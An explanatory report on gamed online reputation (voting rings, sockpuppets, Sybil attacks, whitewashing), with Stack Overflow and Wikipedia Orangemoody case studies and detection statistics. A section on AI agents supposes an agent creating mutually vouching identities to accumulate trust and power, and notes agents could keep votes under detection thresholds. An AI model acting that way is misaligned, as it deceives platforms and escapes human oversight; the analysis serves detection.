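# Voting rings, sockpuppet networks and AI agents that accumulate online trust

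## How online reputation works and how it is gamed

A reputation system is a website's rules for turning votes, ratings or a record of past work into a public measure of how far people can trust an account. eBay shows the ratings that buyers and sellers give each other after a sale. Amazon shows each product's average star rating, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow gives members points when others vote for their answers. On Hacker News, a technology news forum owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, an account's "karma" is roughly the upvotes on its posts minus the downvotes. Members need a certain amount of karma before they can downvote a comment or flag a post as breaking the rules.

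Such scores let strangers rely on a record of past behaviour. A buyer who has never met a seller, and will never deal with that seller again, can read what several hundred earlier buyers reported. The scores also discourage cheating, because a seller with a bad record can lose future sales. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) describes an eBay buyer whose order went wrong by accident. The seller sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. If the buyer agreed, the seller's record would omit a true report of the problem.

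A record with that much value is worth faking. (It is also worth spending: a trader may build a good name honestly and then cash it in with one large fraud, a temptation that Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model for markets of AI agents.)

### Fake people, friendly votes and fresh starts

A sockpuppet is an account that someone presents as an independent person while also running others. The operator is the person, organisation or AI system that controls it. The practice is older than the internet. *Explaining sockpuppet* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Walt Whitman and Anthony Burgess both wrote anonymous, flattering reviews of their own books. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical modern case, in which someone used one account to call a blog possibly the best they had ever read and a second account to thank the first. Another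 reader told the author to stop talking to himself. The paper counts any account whose owner has a second one as a sockpuppet, including some that people ran openly under similar names. One account supported the other in discussions in 30% of the pairs and attacked it in 10%, but most pairs did neither.

A voting ring is a group of accounts that repeatedly vote for one another. One operator may run all the accounts, or each may belong to a different person, as when ten friends in a group chat upvote whatever any of them posts. In *I almost got banned from Hacker News*, Geerling warns that the forum eventually catches both paid and informal rings. Its rules forbid asking for upvotes at all, on the grounds that members should vote for what interests them.

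In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence in a system by creating many identities that the system treats as separate parties. For example, a fan might open fifty email addresses and use them to vote fifty times in an online poll. Unlike a sockpuppet in an argument, these fake voters need no personality or history, because the poll only counts votes.

Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one, as when a seller with many complaints re-registers with another email address. Friedman and Resnick describe a crueller version in online support groups for the sick, where people who had faked severe illnesses came back under new names after the group found them out.

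All these methods manufacture reputation or protect an operator from a bad one. Reputation is manufactured when it rests on votes, ratings or endorsements from accounts that are not independent, and earned when it rests on real contributions that independent people have judged. For example, a restaurant that buys two hundred five-star reviews from a broker has a manufactured reputation. Motive does not affect the distinction. A volunteer who fixes software bugs well for two years, hoping to be given the project's passwords, has an earned reputation whatever they plan to do with them.

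Stack Overflow's *more voting anomalies* (2009) assured members that "it will always be easier to earn reputation legitimately" than to game the system. Whether that is true depends heavily on how much money or effort a fake identity takes.

### Why one party can pass for many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on an open network can tell from messages alone whether two identities belong to two parties or to one. A trusted agency could certify that each identity has a different owner. Without one, the computer must either test new identities itself or accept those that existing members vouch for, and Douceur proved that both methods can let one party pass as several.

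A test meant to limit each newcomer to one account has to be a task that one party could not perform twice in the time allowed. Suppose a site makes every newcomer solve a puzzle that keeps a cheap laptop busy for a minute. An operator with five hundred times the laptop's computing power can solve five hundred puzzles in that minute and register five hundred accounts, even if all newcomers must take the test at the same moment. If they can take it one after another, the operator can solve a puzzle, register an account and start again, so there is no limit to the number of accounts.

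Vouching works no better, because if three members are enough to admit a newcomer, an operator with three accounts can admit any number more. Even an operator with one laptop and no accomplices can exploit poor coordination among honest members. If 900 honest members test newcomers at different times, the operator can present a new identity to each group of three and end up with 300 accounts, each vouched for by three honest members.

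These defences hold only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and more participants must vouch for an identity than there are cheats. Douceur considered those conditions unrealistic for any large system. The remaining options are a trusted authority or a resource so scarce that nobody can get much more of it than anyone else. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification could end Sybil attacks completely, but it requires an authority that gives each party exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no way to ensure that.

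Many sites rely on an authority that exists for another purpose. A site that texts a code to a new member's phone, for example, relies on telephone companies to keep numbers scarce. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that in the year to July 2025, vendors who get fake accounts past this check charged on average $4.93 per account in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The worldwide average for an Amazon account was $0.12. The phone check therefore puts a price on each fake account, but in most places that price is only pennies. The vendors' service does not always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers succeeded 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the gap came from the kind of number used, because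 platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers, while a physical SIM card looks like any customer's.

Other work leaves identities easy to create but tries to make fake ones useless. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a proof that no score can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all accounts alike, whereas some scores that start from chosen trusted accounts can. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of starting from trusted accounts to payment records.

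### Why newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

Whitewashing needs only one new name at a time, and Friedman and Resnick modeled the harm it does to a community. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player can look up the record attached to the other's current name. In every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

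Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, so a rule-breaker gains nothing. If players can change names at no cost, a cheat can escape this punishment by entering the next round as an apparent newcomer. The community could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single malicious member or accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

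In the convention that survives, newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat them some of the time, and they put up with it until they have a record of their own. A new name is then worth less than an old one in good standing, so nobody gains by throwing the old one away. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, against 1 with permanent names. If a tenth leave each round, the average is about 0.95. The loss is modest, but honest newcomers bear it, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does appreciably better. Their paper, published in a journal in 2001, therefore treats distrust of newcomers as an unavoidable drawback of easily replaced names.

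Real communities are wary of newcomers, much as in the model. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and traders of *Magic* playing cards expected whoever lacked a reputation to send a card first. Hacker News shows the names of new accounts in green. As a side effect, old accounts with clean histories become worth buying, and Prost lists the trade in established identities among the standard attacks.

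An entry fee for each new name could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps poor honest people out. Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate system, in which an intermediary checks who a person is and issues one pseudonym per person for each community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym went to whom. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from the occasional mistake, by bringing back a trusted authority. Douceur's argument also leads to the need for one.

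### The traces that investigators use

Most sites have no such authority and look for traces instead. A detection signal is an observable trace that separates gamed from genuine activity.

| Signal | What an investigator looks for |
|---|---|
| Wording | Phrases, mistakes or habits of style that several accounts share |
| Timing | Accounts that register, post or vote within minutes of one another |
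| Interaction graph | Dense knots in a map that joins accounts and items by votes, reviews or payments |
| Device and network traces | One internet address, phone or browser behind many accounts |
| Account history | Accounts that are new, empty, or active only when somebody needs a vote |
| Cost or proof of a transaction | Evidence that a reviewer bought the product, or paid something for the right to rate it |
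| Link to a legal person | A passport, company registration or bank account that makes somebody answerable |

A single shared trace, such as an internet address, is rarely enough to show that one person runs two accounts. Kumar and colleagues had the full records of nine discussion communities with 2.9 million users. They first discarded the busiest 5% of internet addresses, because a whole organisation or even a country may share one. They then attributed two accounts to the same person only if both had posted from the same address, in the same discussion and within fifteen minutes of each other, and had done so in at least three discussions. They identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups.

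They then trained statistical models on those cases. Given one pair of sockpuppets and one pair of ordinary users, the model scored the sockpuppets higher 90% of the time. With single accounts, the figure fell to 68%, where chance would give 50%. Most of the evidence that an account is a sockpuppet comes from what it does together with other accounts.

### How many accusations are wrong

Ground truth is independent knowledge of which accounts or items are fraudulent, against which a detector can be tested. Kumar and colleagues had none, so those figures come from testing their models against labels they had inferred from IP addresses and timing. The labels would have missed any operator who used a separate connection for each account.

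Once researchers have ground truth about which accounts are fraudulent, they can measure a detector's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent accounts that the detector flags. Raising one tends to lower the other. Kumar and colleagues chose strict criteria to favor precision, accepting that looser criteria might have found more sockpuppets but with more false alarms.

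A detector can catch most fake accounts (high recall) even when many of the accounts it flags are honest (low precision). Suppose a site has 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 honest accounts because there are so many of them. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 49%. If 10% of the accounts were fake, the same detector's precision would be about 91%.

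This arithmetic is a reason to combine signals. If the site acts only when a second, equally accurate and fully independent detector also flags an account, it accuses 9,025 fakes and just 99 honest accounts. But real signals are rarely independent. For example, colleagues in one office share an internet address and may well read the same link at the same time.

Voting-ring detectors sometimes raise false alarms. A Hacker News moderator who posts as dang explained that one story had missed the front page because it set off the forum's detector, and that the moderators had then reversed the penalty. A reader suspected that several people had tried to submit the same article and that the site had sent each of them to the existing post, where they upvoted it. Somebody noticed that error, but missed fakes are harder to count because an account that nobody suspects does not appear in the statistics.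 Claims about recall (the share of fakes that a detector catches) therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake).

### When the operator is an AI agent

Wording, timing and account history can reveal gaming largely because running many convincing accounts by hand is tedious, and people in a hurry repeat themselves. An AI agent is a language model that can act over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code repository or a payment account. It can write every post afresh and leave days between votes with little extra effort. The practical question for the cases is which signals still separate gamed from genuine activity once capable agents run the accounts.

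An AI system might also use reputation to seek power, meaning resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what its assigned task needs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another until other agents trust it. They propose tying each identity to a verified person or organisation, so that a hundred endorsements from one source can be disregarded. That would not address a second process they describe, "reputation capture", in which agents with good standing attract more business, collect more ratings from it, and entrench themselves whatever the quality of their work. Reid and colleagues consider agents' capture of such shared systems plausible in theory but not yet observed at scale.

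What the evidence shows depends on who is acting. A person may run the accounts in a voting ring or sockpuppet network by hand or direct an AI agent to run them, and an agent might also run them without instruction. If people have used agents to collect votes, then agents are capable of it, but that doesn't establish whether any agent would try it unasked.

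## Stack Overflow: voting rings on a question-and-answer site

Programmers use Stack Overflow to ask how to fix a piece of code, and other programmers answer without pay. Every account starts with one point. According to Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, each upvote on a question or answer earns its author 10 points, and each downvote takes away 2. When the asker accepts an answer, the answerer gets 15 points and the asker gets 2. Members can also offer a bounty of 50 to 500 points from their own score to attract answers to a neglected question. A member can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and suggested edits, but accepted answers and bounties don't count towards that limit.

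### What the points buy

A high score may help a programmer find work, and it also unlocks powers on the site. Stack Overflow's *Membership Has Its Privileges* (2010) lists 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000 points as the milestones. At 2,000 points, members can edit other people's posts without review, and at 3,000 they can vote to close questions. Stack Overflow's *New 10k Rep Tools Now Available* (2009) announced that members with 10,000 points could see and restore deleted posts and vote to delete questions that had been closed for two days. They could also see the lists that staff used to watch for odd activity, such as the questions gaining votes fastest. A voting ring that got one of its members to 10,000 points would have had access to the same lists, although the company noted that nearly all of the information was already public.

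For most of the site's history, members needed 15 points to upvote, which kept new sockpuppets from voting until they had earned some reputation. A single accepted answer was enough, since it took an account from 1 point to 16. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) quotes a complaint about new users who answered one another's off-topic questions and accepted the answers in under five minutes, before anybody could close the questions. They then had enough points to upvote one another.

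The company has since lowered several of these barriers. Stack Overflow's *Community products roadmap update November 2025* (2025) explains that they were once a practical defence against spam and bad actors but had come to shut out newcomers. The company opened voting to all users (Stack Overflow, 2025) and dropped the 20-point requirement for public chat rooms (Stack Overflow, 2026). Newcomers are scarce. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that new questions fell from 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,304 in July 2026. Reputation scores now have another use, however. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) describes a service where AI coding agents look up fixes and contribute their own, and where reputation tied to a linked sign-in is supposed to help keep bad fixes out.

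### How members game the score

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied how people game the site's score by reading other users' complaints about it. In March 2018 they searched for "voting ring" on the two "meta" sites where members discuss the rules. They read a random 1,697 of the 8,551 posts they found, and only 74 described a way to game the score. This section follows the 2021 preprint, which sorts these into six types. The published version, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2024), has four.

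Voting rings take two forms. In one, a member asks a question, friends answer it, and they all upvote one another on the same page. One complaint described many students from a single university who had created dozens of accounts, posted terrible questions, answered them with mostly plagiarised text and upvoted the results. In the other form, a member upvotes a friend's posts across many pages, so each page may look normal on its own.

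Users also game bounties. An asker can award one to a friend instead of to the best answer. One member answered a question on the day they saw its 50-point bounty and heard nothing for five days. Hours before the bounty expired, a new user posted almost the same answer with some names in the code changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes. A bounty like this only transfers points between accounts, but it can do so quickly because it is exempt from the daily limit. In another case, a high-scoring user placed bounties on three questions to raise a lower-scoring user to the level that carries moderation privileges.

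In the second form, the bounty is a pretext for votes. One member of a ring places a bounty on a question, and the others upvote the question. At today's rates, five upvotes recover a 50-point bounty, and any further upvotes are a net gain.

Revenge voting lowers somebody else's score. A member whose post has drawn criticism may go through the critic's posts and downvote them in a batch. Each downvote takes only 2 points from the critic, and victims worried more that their low-scoring posts would stand out less in searches and get fewer readers.

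The other three types are less important here. Badge hunters arrange for a bad question to receive a highly voted answer, which earns the answerer a special badge. Edit gamers make unnecessary changes to other people's posts for 2 points each. In a closing ring, several members flag one person's posts for closure, though the member quoted on closing rings was unsure whether they were malicious.

Voting rings came up most often in the sample, but the researchers had searched for the words "voting ring", so this doesn't support the preprint's conclusion that voting rings are the most prevalent type. The sample is better evidence of which schemes exist than of how common each is.

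### Cancelled votes and a secret method

Stack Overflow began cancelling votes long before anybody studied the problem. In December 2008 it started running a daily script to remove the most extreme voting patterns. The following March, it announced that it could also detect sockpuppets automatically. It would delete any that existed to vote and cancel their votes, and it would nullify voting patterns too far outside the statistical norm. It would not ban anybody, but it would remove the gains every day.

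Moderators later became stricter. In 2016 a moderator told a member of a voting ring that their account had been removed because it had contributed little beyond coordinated votes. The member's friends had contributed more, so they kept their accounts but received a strong warning and lost the coordinated votes.

The company kept its checks secret so that users could not work around them. If it had published a limit of, say, five votes a day for any one author, a ring could have cast four. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often the checks go wrong, and it becomes less effective as people test the checks. Because the script runs daily and members can see changes to their scores, a patient operator can cast a few votes, wait a day and learn which ones survive. *Undetectable micro serial downvoting*, a post on one of the meta sites, assumes that the nightly script looks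 at how many downvotes a person casts in a given time, and complains that the site has no remedy for slower revenge downvoting.

### When thirty of forty votes go to one author

The company has not said what it counts as abnormal, but an invented example shows how such a test could work. Suppose a user has cast 40 upvotes and given 30 of them to one author, who wrote one in a thousand of the posts the user saw. If the user had picked posts at random, the expected number of votes for that author would be 40 × 1/1,000, or 0.04, and the probability of 30 or more would be about 1 in 10⁸¹.

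A much lower threshold would still rule out chance. If a million voters each cast 40 votes at random on a site with a thousand equally prolific authors, nearly 10,000 of them would give three or more votes to the same author, about 90 would give four or more, and probably none would give five. An operator who knew the limit was five could stay below it, and an AI agent could keep count across hundreds of accounts.

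Someone who reads only about one obscure programming language may often vote for the same expert because they keep seeing that expert's posts. If the expert wrote a fifth of the posts this reader saw, chance alone predicts that the expert would get 8 of the reader's 40 votes. A fair test therefore has to compare a user's votes with the posts that the user saw. Comparing them with all posts on the site would flag many of the expert's ordinary readers.

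Even a fair test will flag friends and classmates. Two students on the same course may get stuck on the same exercise, send each other links to their questions and upvote the answers that help. If they only use the site for homework, they may vote for nobody else. The test can show that their votes were not random, but a study group and a ring can leave the same voting records. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a case of two accounts that had answered and voted only for each other. A moderator assumed they were a ring, deleted one and suspended the other. The person who explained this to the suspended user advised them to be careful about sharing posts on social media.

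Stack Overflow's *Why do I have a reputation change on my reputation page* tells members to vote for the post, not the person who wrote it. It forbids voting aimed at a person whatever the reason, even if a member likes one answer and then upvotes everything else its author has written. This rule seems reasonable for cancelling votes, since a friend's vote is not an independent judgment of the post even when the friend means well. Suspending or deleting an account calls for more evidence. The moderator in the 2016 case had some, because the ring had been upvoting poor or incorrect posts.

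### Finding closed groups without seeing the votes

Stack Overflow's public data does not show who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues could not run a test like the one above. They used records of who answered whom instead.

They began with every pair of users who had answered each other's questions in the September 2018 data release, a total of 21,072 users and 50,331 answers. From these they built an interaction graph in which each user is a point and each answer is a line from the asker to the answerer, marked with how long the answer took and whether the asker accepted it.

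They then divided the graph into groups with the Louvain method, a standard procedure that starts with every user alone and moves users between groups as long as a quantity called modularity rises:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of answers that users i and j have exchanged, kᵢ is the number that user i has exchanged with anybody, and m is the total number of answers. δ is 1 if the two users are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The bracket compares the number of answers two users exchanged with the number expected if the same answers had been shared out at random. If two users exchanged 13 answers with each other and none with anybody else in a graph of 50,000 answers, the random figure is 13 × 13/100,000, or about 0.002, so the method puts them in the same group.

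Many of the resulting groups are just people with a common interest. The researchers kept only isolated groups, those with no lines to the rest of the graph, and then applied one of three further tests:

- The members exchanged at least eight answers, all of them within 24 hours of the question.
- The members exchanged at least ten answers, and the askers accepted every one.
- The members posted nearly identical questions, or nearly identical questions and answers.

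Researchers also look for tight groups among paid app reviewers, but members of these groups review the same products and don't need to interact with each other.

The one-day limit is a weak test because some rings on the site finish in five minutes. When the researchers looked for groups with at least eight answers and required those answers within an hour, only three groups with eight users were left. The groups may also be less isolated than they seem, because the graph appears to leave out one-way help. Two friends who had also answered hundreds of strangers could still look like a closed group if none of those strangers had ever answered them.

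### Finding sudden jumps in score

The second algorithm is meant for people who game the score without keeping to a closed group. It compares each user's score in two data releases about three months apart. If a user gained δ points and active users gained ρ on average, the user's departure from normal is

Φ = (δ − ρ)/ρ

and the algorithm flags anybody whose Φ exceeds a set threshold. The researchers tried thresholds of 28, 65 and 130. The average gain was only about 15 points, so these correspond to gains of roughly 435, 990 and 1,965 points in a quarter. A member who reached the daily limit of 200 points could pass even the highest threshold in ten days without breaking any rule.

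A single popular post can make a member's reputation jump, so the jump test alone could not distinguish that kind of success from fraud. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues examined 93,053 members with at least 1,000 points each. A typical member's best answer had supplied 12% of their score, and one member had earned 89% of some 38,000 points from a single question with 6,808 upvotes.

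To check both algorithms, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked up flagged users on the site and counted how many had lost points to its enforcement.

| Test | Users flagged | Users checked | Share who had lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group, at least 8 answers, all within 24 hours | 111 | 111 | 73% |
| Closed group, at least 10 answers, all accepted | 69 | 64 | 69% |
| Closed group, nearly identical questions | 81 | 81 | 41% |
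| Closed group, nearly identical questions and answers | 16 | 16 | 62% |
| Gain above about 435 points | 20,566 | 84 | 61% |
| Gain above about 990 points | 7,380 | 87 | 86% |
| Gain above about 1,965 points | 1,858 | 91 | 87% |

### What the site's penalties can confirm

In the preprint, the researchers summarize these results by saying that 60 to 80% of flagged users had lost points. They call these shares precision, although they had only each member's public score history and did not know who had actually cheated. They counted a flagged user as a probable fraud if the history showed a "voting corrected" event, meaning the site had cancelled votes, or a "User was removed" event, meaning a voter's account had been removed along with its votes.

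Neither event proves that the person who received the votes cheated. According to the site's help text, "voting corrected" does not mean a member has done anything wrong, since an admirer or an angry stranger can cause it. "User was removed" can appear because a voter asked the site to delete their account. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and, although they think it is rare, call the frauds "probable" because of it.

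Popular members also have more voters to lose. If 1 voter in 200 eventually leaves or gets banned, a member with votes from 10 people has a 5% chance of seeing at least one "User was removed" event, while a member with votes from 500 people has a 92% chance. The jump test selects people who have received many votes, so it could score well on this measure even if all those people were honest. The small size of their losses also fits this explanation. Users whom the jump test flagged and the site had penalised lost an average of 147 points, less than 1% of their average score of 19,190. In the closed groups, the average loss was 260 points, nearly 5% of the average score of 5,501, which looks more like gaming.

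The researchers had a comparison that might have settled this. They checked 100 members whose gains were merely above average and found such events for only 7%. However, they checked those members' histories only for the three months between two data releases, while they describe downloading flagged users' entire histories. Some of the gap may come from looking further back in the flagged users' histories.

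Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also argue that the agreement is convincing because neither they nor the company knew how the other's detector worked. That rules out copying, but two detectors can independently make the same mistake, and both might well flag a pair of classmates who only ever help each other. The measure can also understate the algorithms' accuracy, because a ring that the site never noticed counts as a false alarm and accounts that the site deleted outright are missing from the data. Of the 37 closed groups with fast answers, the site had penalised at least one member in 81% but every member in only 54%. The researchers suspect that the site missed the remaining members, though some of them may just have been friends of a cheat.

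The claims about recall are weaker still. For the test based on fast answers, the preprint reports a "relative recall" of 89%, estimated from a sample of users the test had not flagged. Based on a calculation from the published figures, that sample contained about 80 users, about 10 of whom had also lost points. Flagged users were nearly six times as likely as the others to have lost points, which is decent evidence that the site penalises members of closed groups more often. But if one in eight of all unflagged users in the graph had also lost points, the test found only about 3% of the users the site had penalised. It could still help moderators choose which accounts to examine, as the researchers propose.

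## Wikipedia: the Orangemoody network and the investigation of sockpuppets

Wikipedia doesn't score its accounts, but anyone can read almost every edit an account has made, whereas Stack Overflow publishes a score and keeps the votes behind it secret. Each Wikipedia article has a history page listing its earlier versions and who wrote them, and each account has a page listing its contributions. An editor deciding whether to trust a stranger can look up the account's age, what it has worked on and how often other people have undone its changes.

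Some trust takes the form of user rights, which are permissions to do more on the site. The first rights are automatic. On the English Wikipedia, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" once it is four days old and has made ten edits. Its owner can then move a draft into the encyclopedia and edit some pages that are closed to newer accounts. The community grants higher rights. Administrators, who can block accounts and delete pages, get the role after a public discussion of their record. The English Wikipedia had 1,343 administrators in 2015, according to ThinkProgress' *Wikipedia Editors Uncover Extortion Scam And Extensive Cybercrime Syndicate*, and 909 in 2023, according to Mielinytė's *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia* (2023).

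Standing also matters in discussions. Editors decide by consensus whether to delete an article or how to word a disputed passage, so one person with five accounts can look like five people who agree. Extra accounts also get around the limit on undoing other people's changes. Each editor may do this three times on one article in 24 hours, so someone with three accounts can do it nine times. Accounts are easy to open because Wikipedia doesn't require an email address. Mielinytė notes that Wikipedia allows second accounts and calls one a sockpuppet only if its owner uses it to break the rules.

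### Selling articles to people whose drafts had failed

In 2015 a network of sockpuppets used this kind of standing to take money from small businesses and minor celebrities. Volunteers called the case Orangemoody, after the first account they identified. They found activity from April to August of that year and suspected that the scheme had started earlier (Slate, 2015).

The network looked for customers among people who had already tried to get an article and failed. New editors often submit a draft to a queue, where experienced volunteers accept or decline it. Declined drafts stay public for a while, so the network could see who wanted an article and why a reviewer had declined the draft. The network also looked through deleted articles.

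The scammers then offered to help. Merrill and Owen (2015) interviewed several of the targets for *Wikipedia rocked by 'rogue editors' blackmail scam targeting small businesses and celebrities*. Dan Thompson, who managed a British holiday company, had tried to create a page about it. A few days later somebody told him that the draft had failed because the company was not notable enough, and offered to rewrite it and "use my privileges to publish it". A new version soon appeared online, and Thompson paid the $400 he was asked for. The page then disappeared. The founder of an online toy shop got a similar offer for $150, but became suspicious and didn't pay.

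The accounts that did this work had made enough small edits to become autoconfirmed and look established. Once a customer had paid, a second account from the same network "reviewed" the article and moved it into the encyclopedia. To the customer, this looked like approval by an independent editor.

The network also charged for protection, asking at least one customer for $30 a month to maintain and defend an article. According to ThinkProgress, it would use one account to threaten to delete a page and another to promise that the page would be safe. Merrill and Owen add that the network may have caused some of the original rejections. It is unclear how much the network earned. If all 210 articles that volunteers later deleted had brought in $30 a month, the total would have been $6,300 a month, on top of the publishing fees.

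Anyone can get the right to move a draft into the encyclopedia within four days, but Thompson took the word "privileges" to mean that he was dealing with someone at Wikipedia. An experienced editor could have seen from the public record how little standing such an account had, but a toy shop owner would not know where to look. The network's modest reputation was probably more useful with outsiders than with other editors.

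### How volunteers linked 381 accounts

The inquiry began in early July 2015 and took about two months. According to ThinkProgress, editors first became suspicious because several usernames worked on the same group of articles, wrote in similar language and copied one another's behaviour. Investigators then used CheckUser, a restricted tool that shows the network addresses behind an account's edits, to connect the articles to a cluster of addresses. At the end of August they announced that they had blocked 381 accounts.

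Much of this evidence came from the scheme itself, because a network that uses one account to publish an article and another to approve it repeatedly brings its accounts together on the same pages. The articles also resembled one another. They were mostly promotional pieces about businesses, business people and artists, often with biased information and text that may have infringed copyright. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, wrote in its announcement that the edits were similar enough for the community to believe that one coordinated group had made them (reproduced in Price, 2015, *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*).

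That is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show how many people were involved. One person could have run all 381 accounts, or a few dozen people could have worked from the same instructions. When the story was first reported, nobody had identified whoever ran the accounts. The investigators had looked only at activity on Wikipedia, not at financial records, although several customers had paid and could presumably have said where the money went. ThinkProgress explains that a criminal case would be difficult because it would require identifying people on a site that forbids editors to reveal one another's identities.

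Two years earlier, volunteers had blocked more than 250 accounts connected with Wiki-PR, a Texas consulting firm that advertised a network of established editors and administrators who would edit clients' pages. As far as anybody knew, customers came to Wiki-PR, whereas Orangemoody sought them out. The Foundation sent Wiki-PR a cease-and-desist letter and later changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose that they were paid. It had only monitored the volunteers' investigation of Wiki-PR, but its staff took an active part in the Orangemoody inquiry, according to *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. The ban on Wiki-PR may not have achieved much, since former employees said that another firm started by the same founders kept editing clients' articles.

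### From a public report to a block

Most cases are much smaller than Orangemoody and go through a standing procedure. Anybody can open a case, with or without an account. Under the rules on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, the reporter files the case under the name of the oldest account they suspect and shows why they think the accounts are connected. The evidence normally consists of "diffs", links that show exactly what an edit added or removed. Volunteers won't investigate a vague report. The reporter usually shouldn't alert the accused, and has to send private material, such as emails, to the investigators instead of posting it on the public page. Suspicions about an administrator go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of senior editors.

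A clerk or an administrator then compares the accounts' behaviour. They might check whether one account started editing just after an administrator blocked another, whether both make the same unusual spelling mistake, or whether both take the same side in the same arguments. Clerks are volunteers who keep the cases in order and ask for more evidence when a report has too little.

If the behaviour is inconclusive, the reporter or the administrator can ask for a technical check. Only a few trusted volunteers, known as checkusers, can carry one out, and the English Wikipedia had 49 in 2023. They can see the network addresses that an account has used and details of the browser and device. Wikimedia developers built their tool to store some of the browser details when somebody edits, logs in or creates an account, and to delete them after 90 days. Checkusers give an opinion on how likely the accounts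 are to be connected. They almost never reveal the address behind a named account.

They also can't search the data just to see whether anything looks suspicious. The rules require clear behavioural evidence first, so they can check the private data only if the public part of the case provides that evidence.

An administrator decides whether to block the accounts temporarily, block them permanently or take no action. The standard is whether the accounts are probably connected, which requires human judgment. *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Wikipedia had identified almost 28,000 people as operators of sockpuppets by October 2026.

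Cases can stay open for anywhere from a few hours to several months. On 11 December 2025, a case filed on 30 August was still waiting for a clerk. By then, any browser details from the day of the report would have passed the 90-day limit, so an operator can benefit from such a delay just by waiting.

### What shared habits and shared addresses can prove

Similar behaviour can show that two accounts have the same aim, and sometimes that they work together, but it rarely proves that one person runs both. Two supporters of the same football club may make the same changes to the same article, and two employees may follow the same instructions from their boss. A shared habit is stronger evidence the more unusual it is. Two accounts that remove the same insult from an article may well be unconnected, but chance is a less likely explanation if both also misquote the same obscure book in the same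 way.

A shared network address links accounts to the same place or connection, but a whole organisation may share one address. Browser details narrow the list of possible users, though many people in the organisation may have the same model of phone. Accounts with different addresses may still belong to one person, who can use a virtual private network (VPN) to route traffic through another computer and hide the real address.

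In 2021 several editors proposed automatically checking every candidate for administrator, to keep long-term abusers out of the role. Some objected because of privacy. The Signpost (2021) reports that others argued on statistical grounds that data from these checks doesn't help when nobody already suspects the candidate.

An invented example shows why that argument is strong. Suppose two unrelated editors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing both a network and a set of browser details. In 2015 up to about 35,000 people a month were active on the English Wikipedia, so a checkuser who compared one candidate with all of them would expect three or four innocent matches. A checkuser who compared the candidate with only five editors, already suspected because of their behaviour, would expect 0.0005 innocent matches, so a match would be strong evidence. The example understates the chance of an innocent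 match among the five, because people who behave alike are often colleagues who share a network.

The check also depends on the honesty and judgment of the people who run it. In 2015 a checkuser linked an account to Grant Shapps, then chairman of Britain's Conservative Party, who denied any connection. A review found the evidence tenuous and the disclosure unjustified, and the checkuser lost access to the tool. A worse failure happened on the Croatian-language Wikipedia, where a far-right group shaped the content for over a decade. Because the community grants the powers of investigation, the group's standing allowed its administrators to install an ally as a checkuser, who fabricated data to make another of them look innocent.

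Neither kind of evidence reveals much about operators who make no mistakes. In *Paid editing with political connections*, Smallbones (2020) investigated a firm with twelve sockpuppets and concluded that nobody would probably have identified the firm without two small editing errors. In January 2026 the journalist Claire Wilmot reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had secretly edited Wikipedia for its clients through a contractor over about a decade. Portland responded that its policy is to strictly follow every platform's guidelines. Wilmot had human sources, and she told Mantzarlis that Wikipedia's public records contained a lot of evidence that corroborated them. Those records had been available for years, but they were much easier to interpret after insiders explained where to look.

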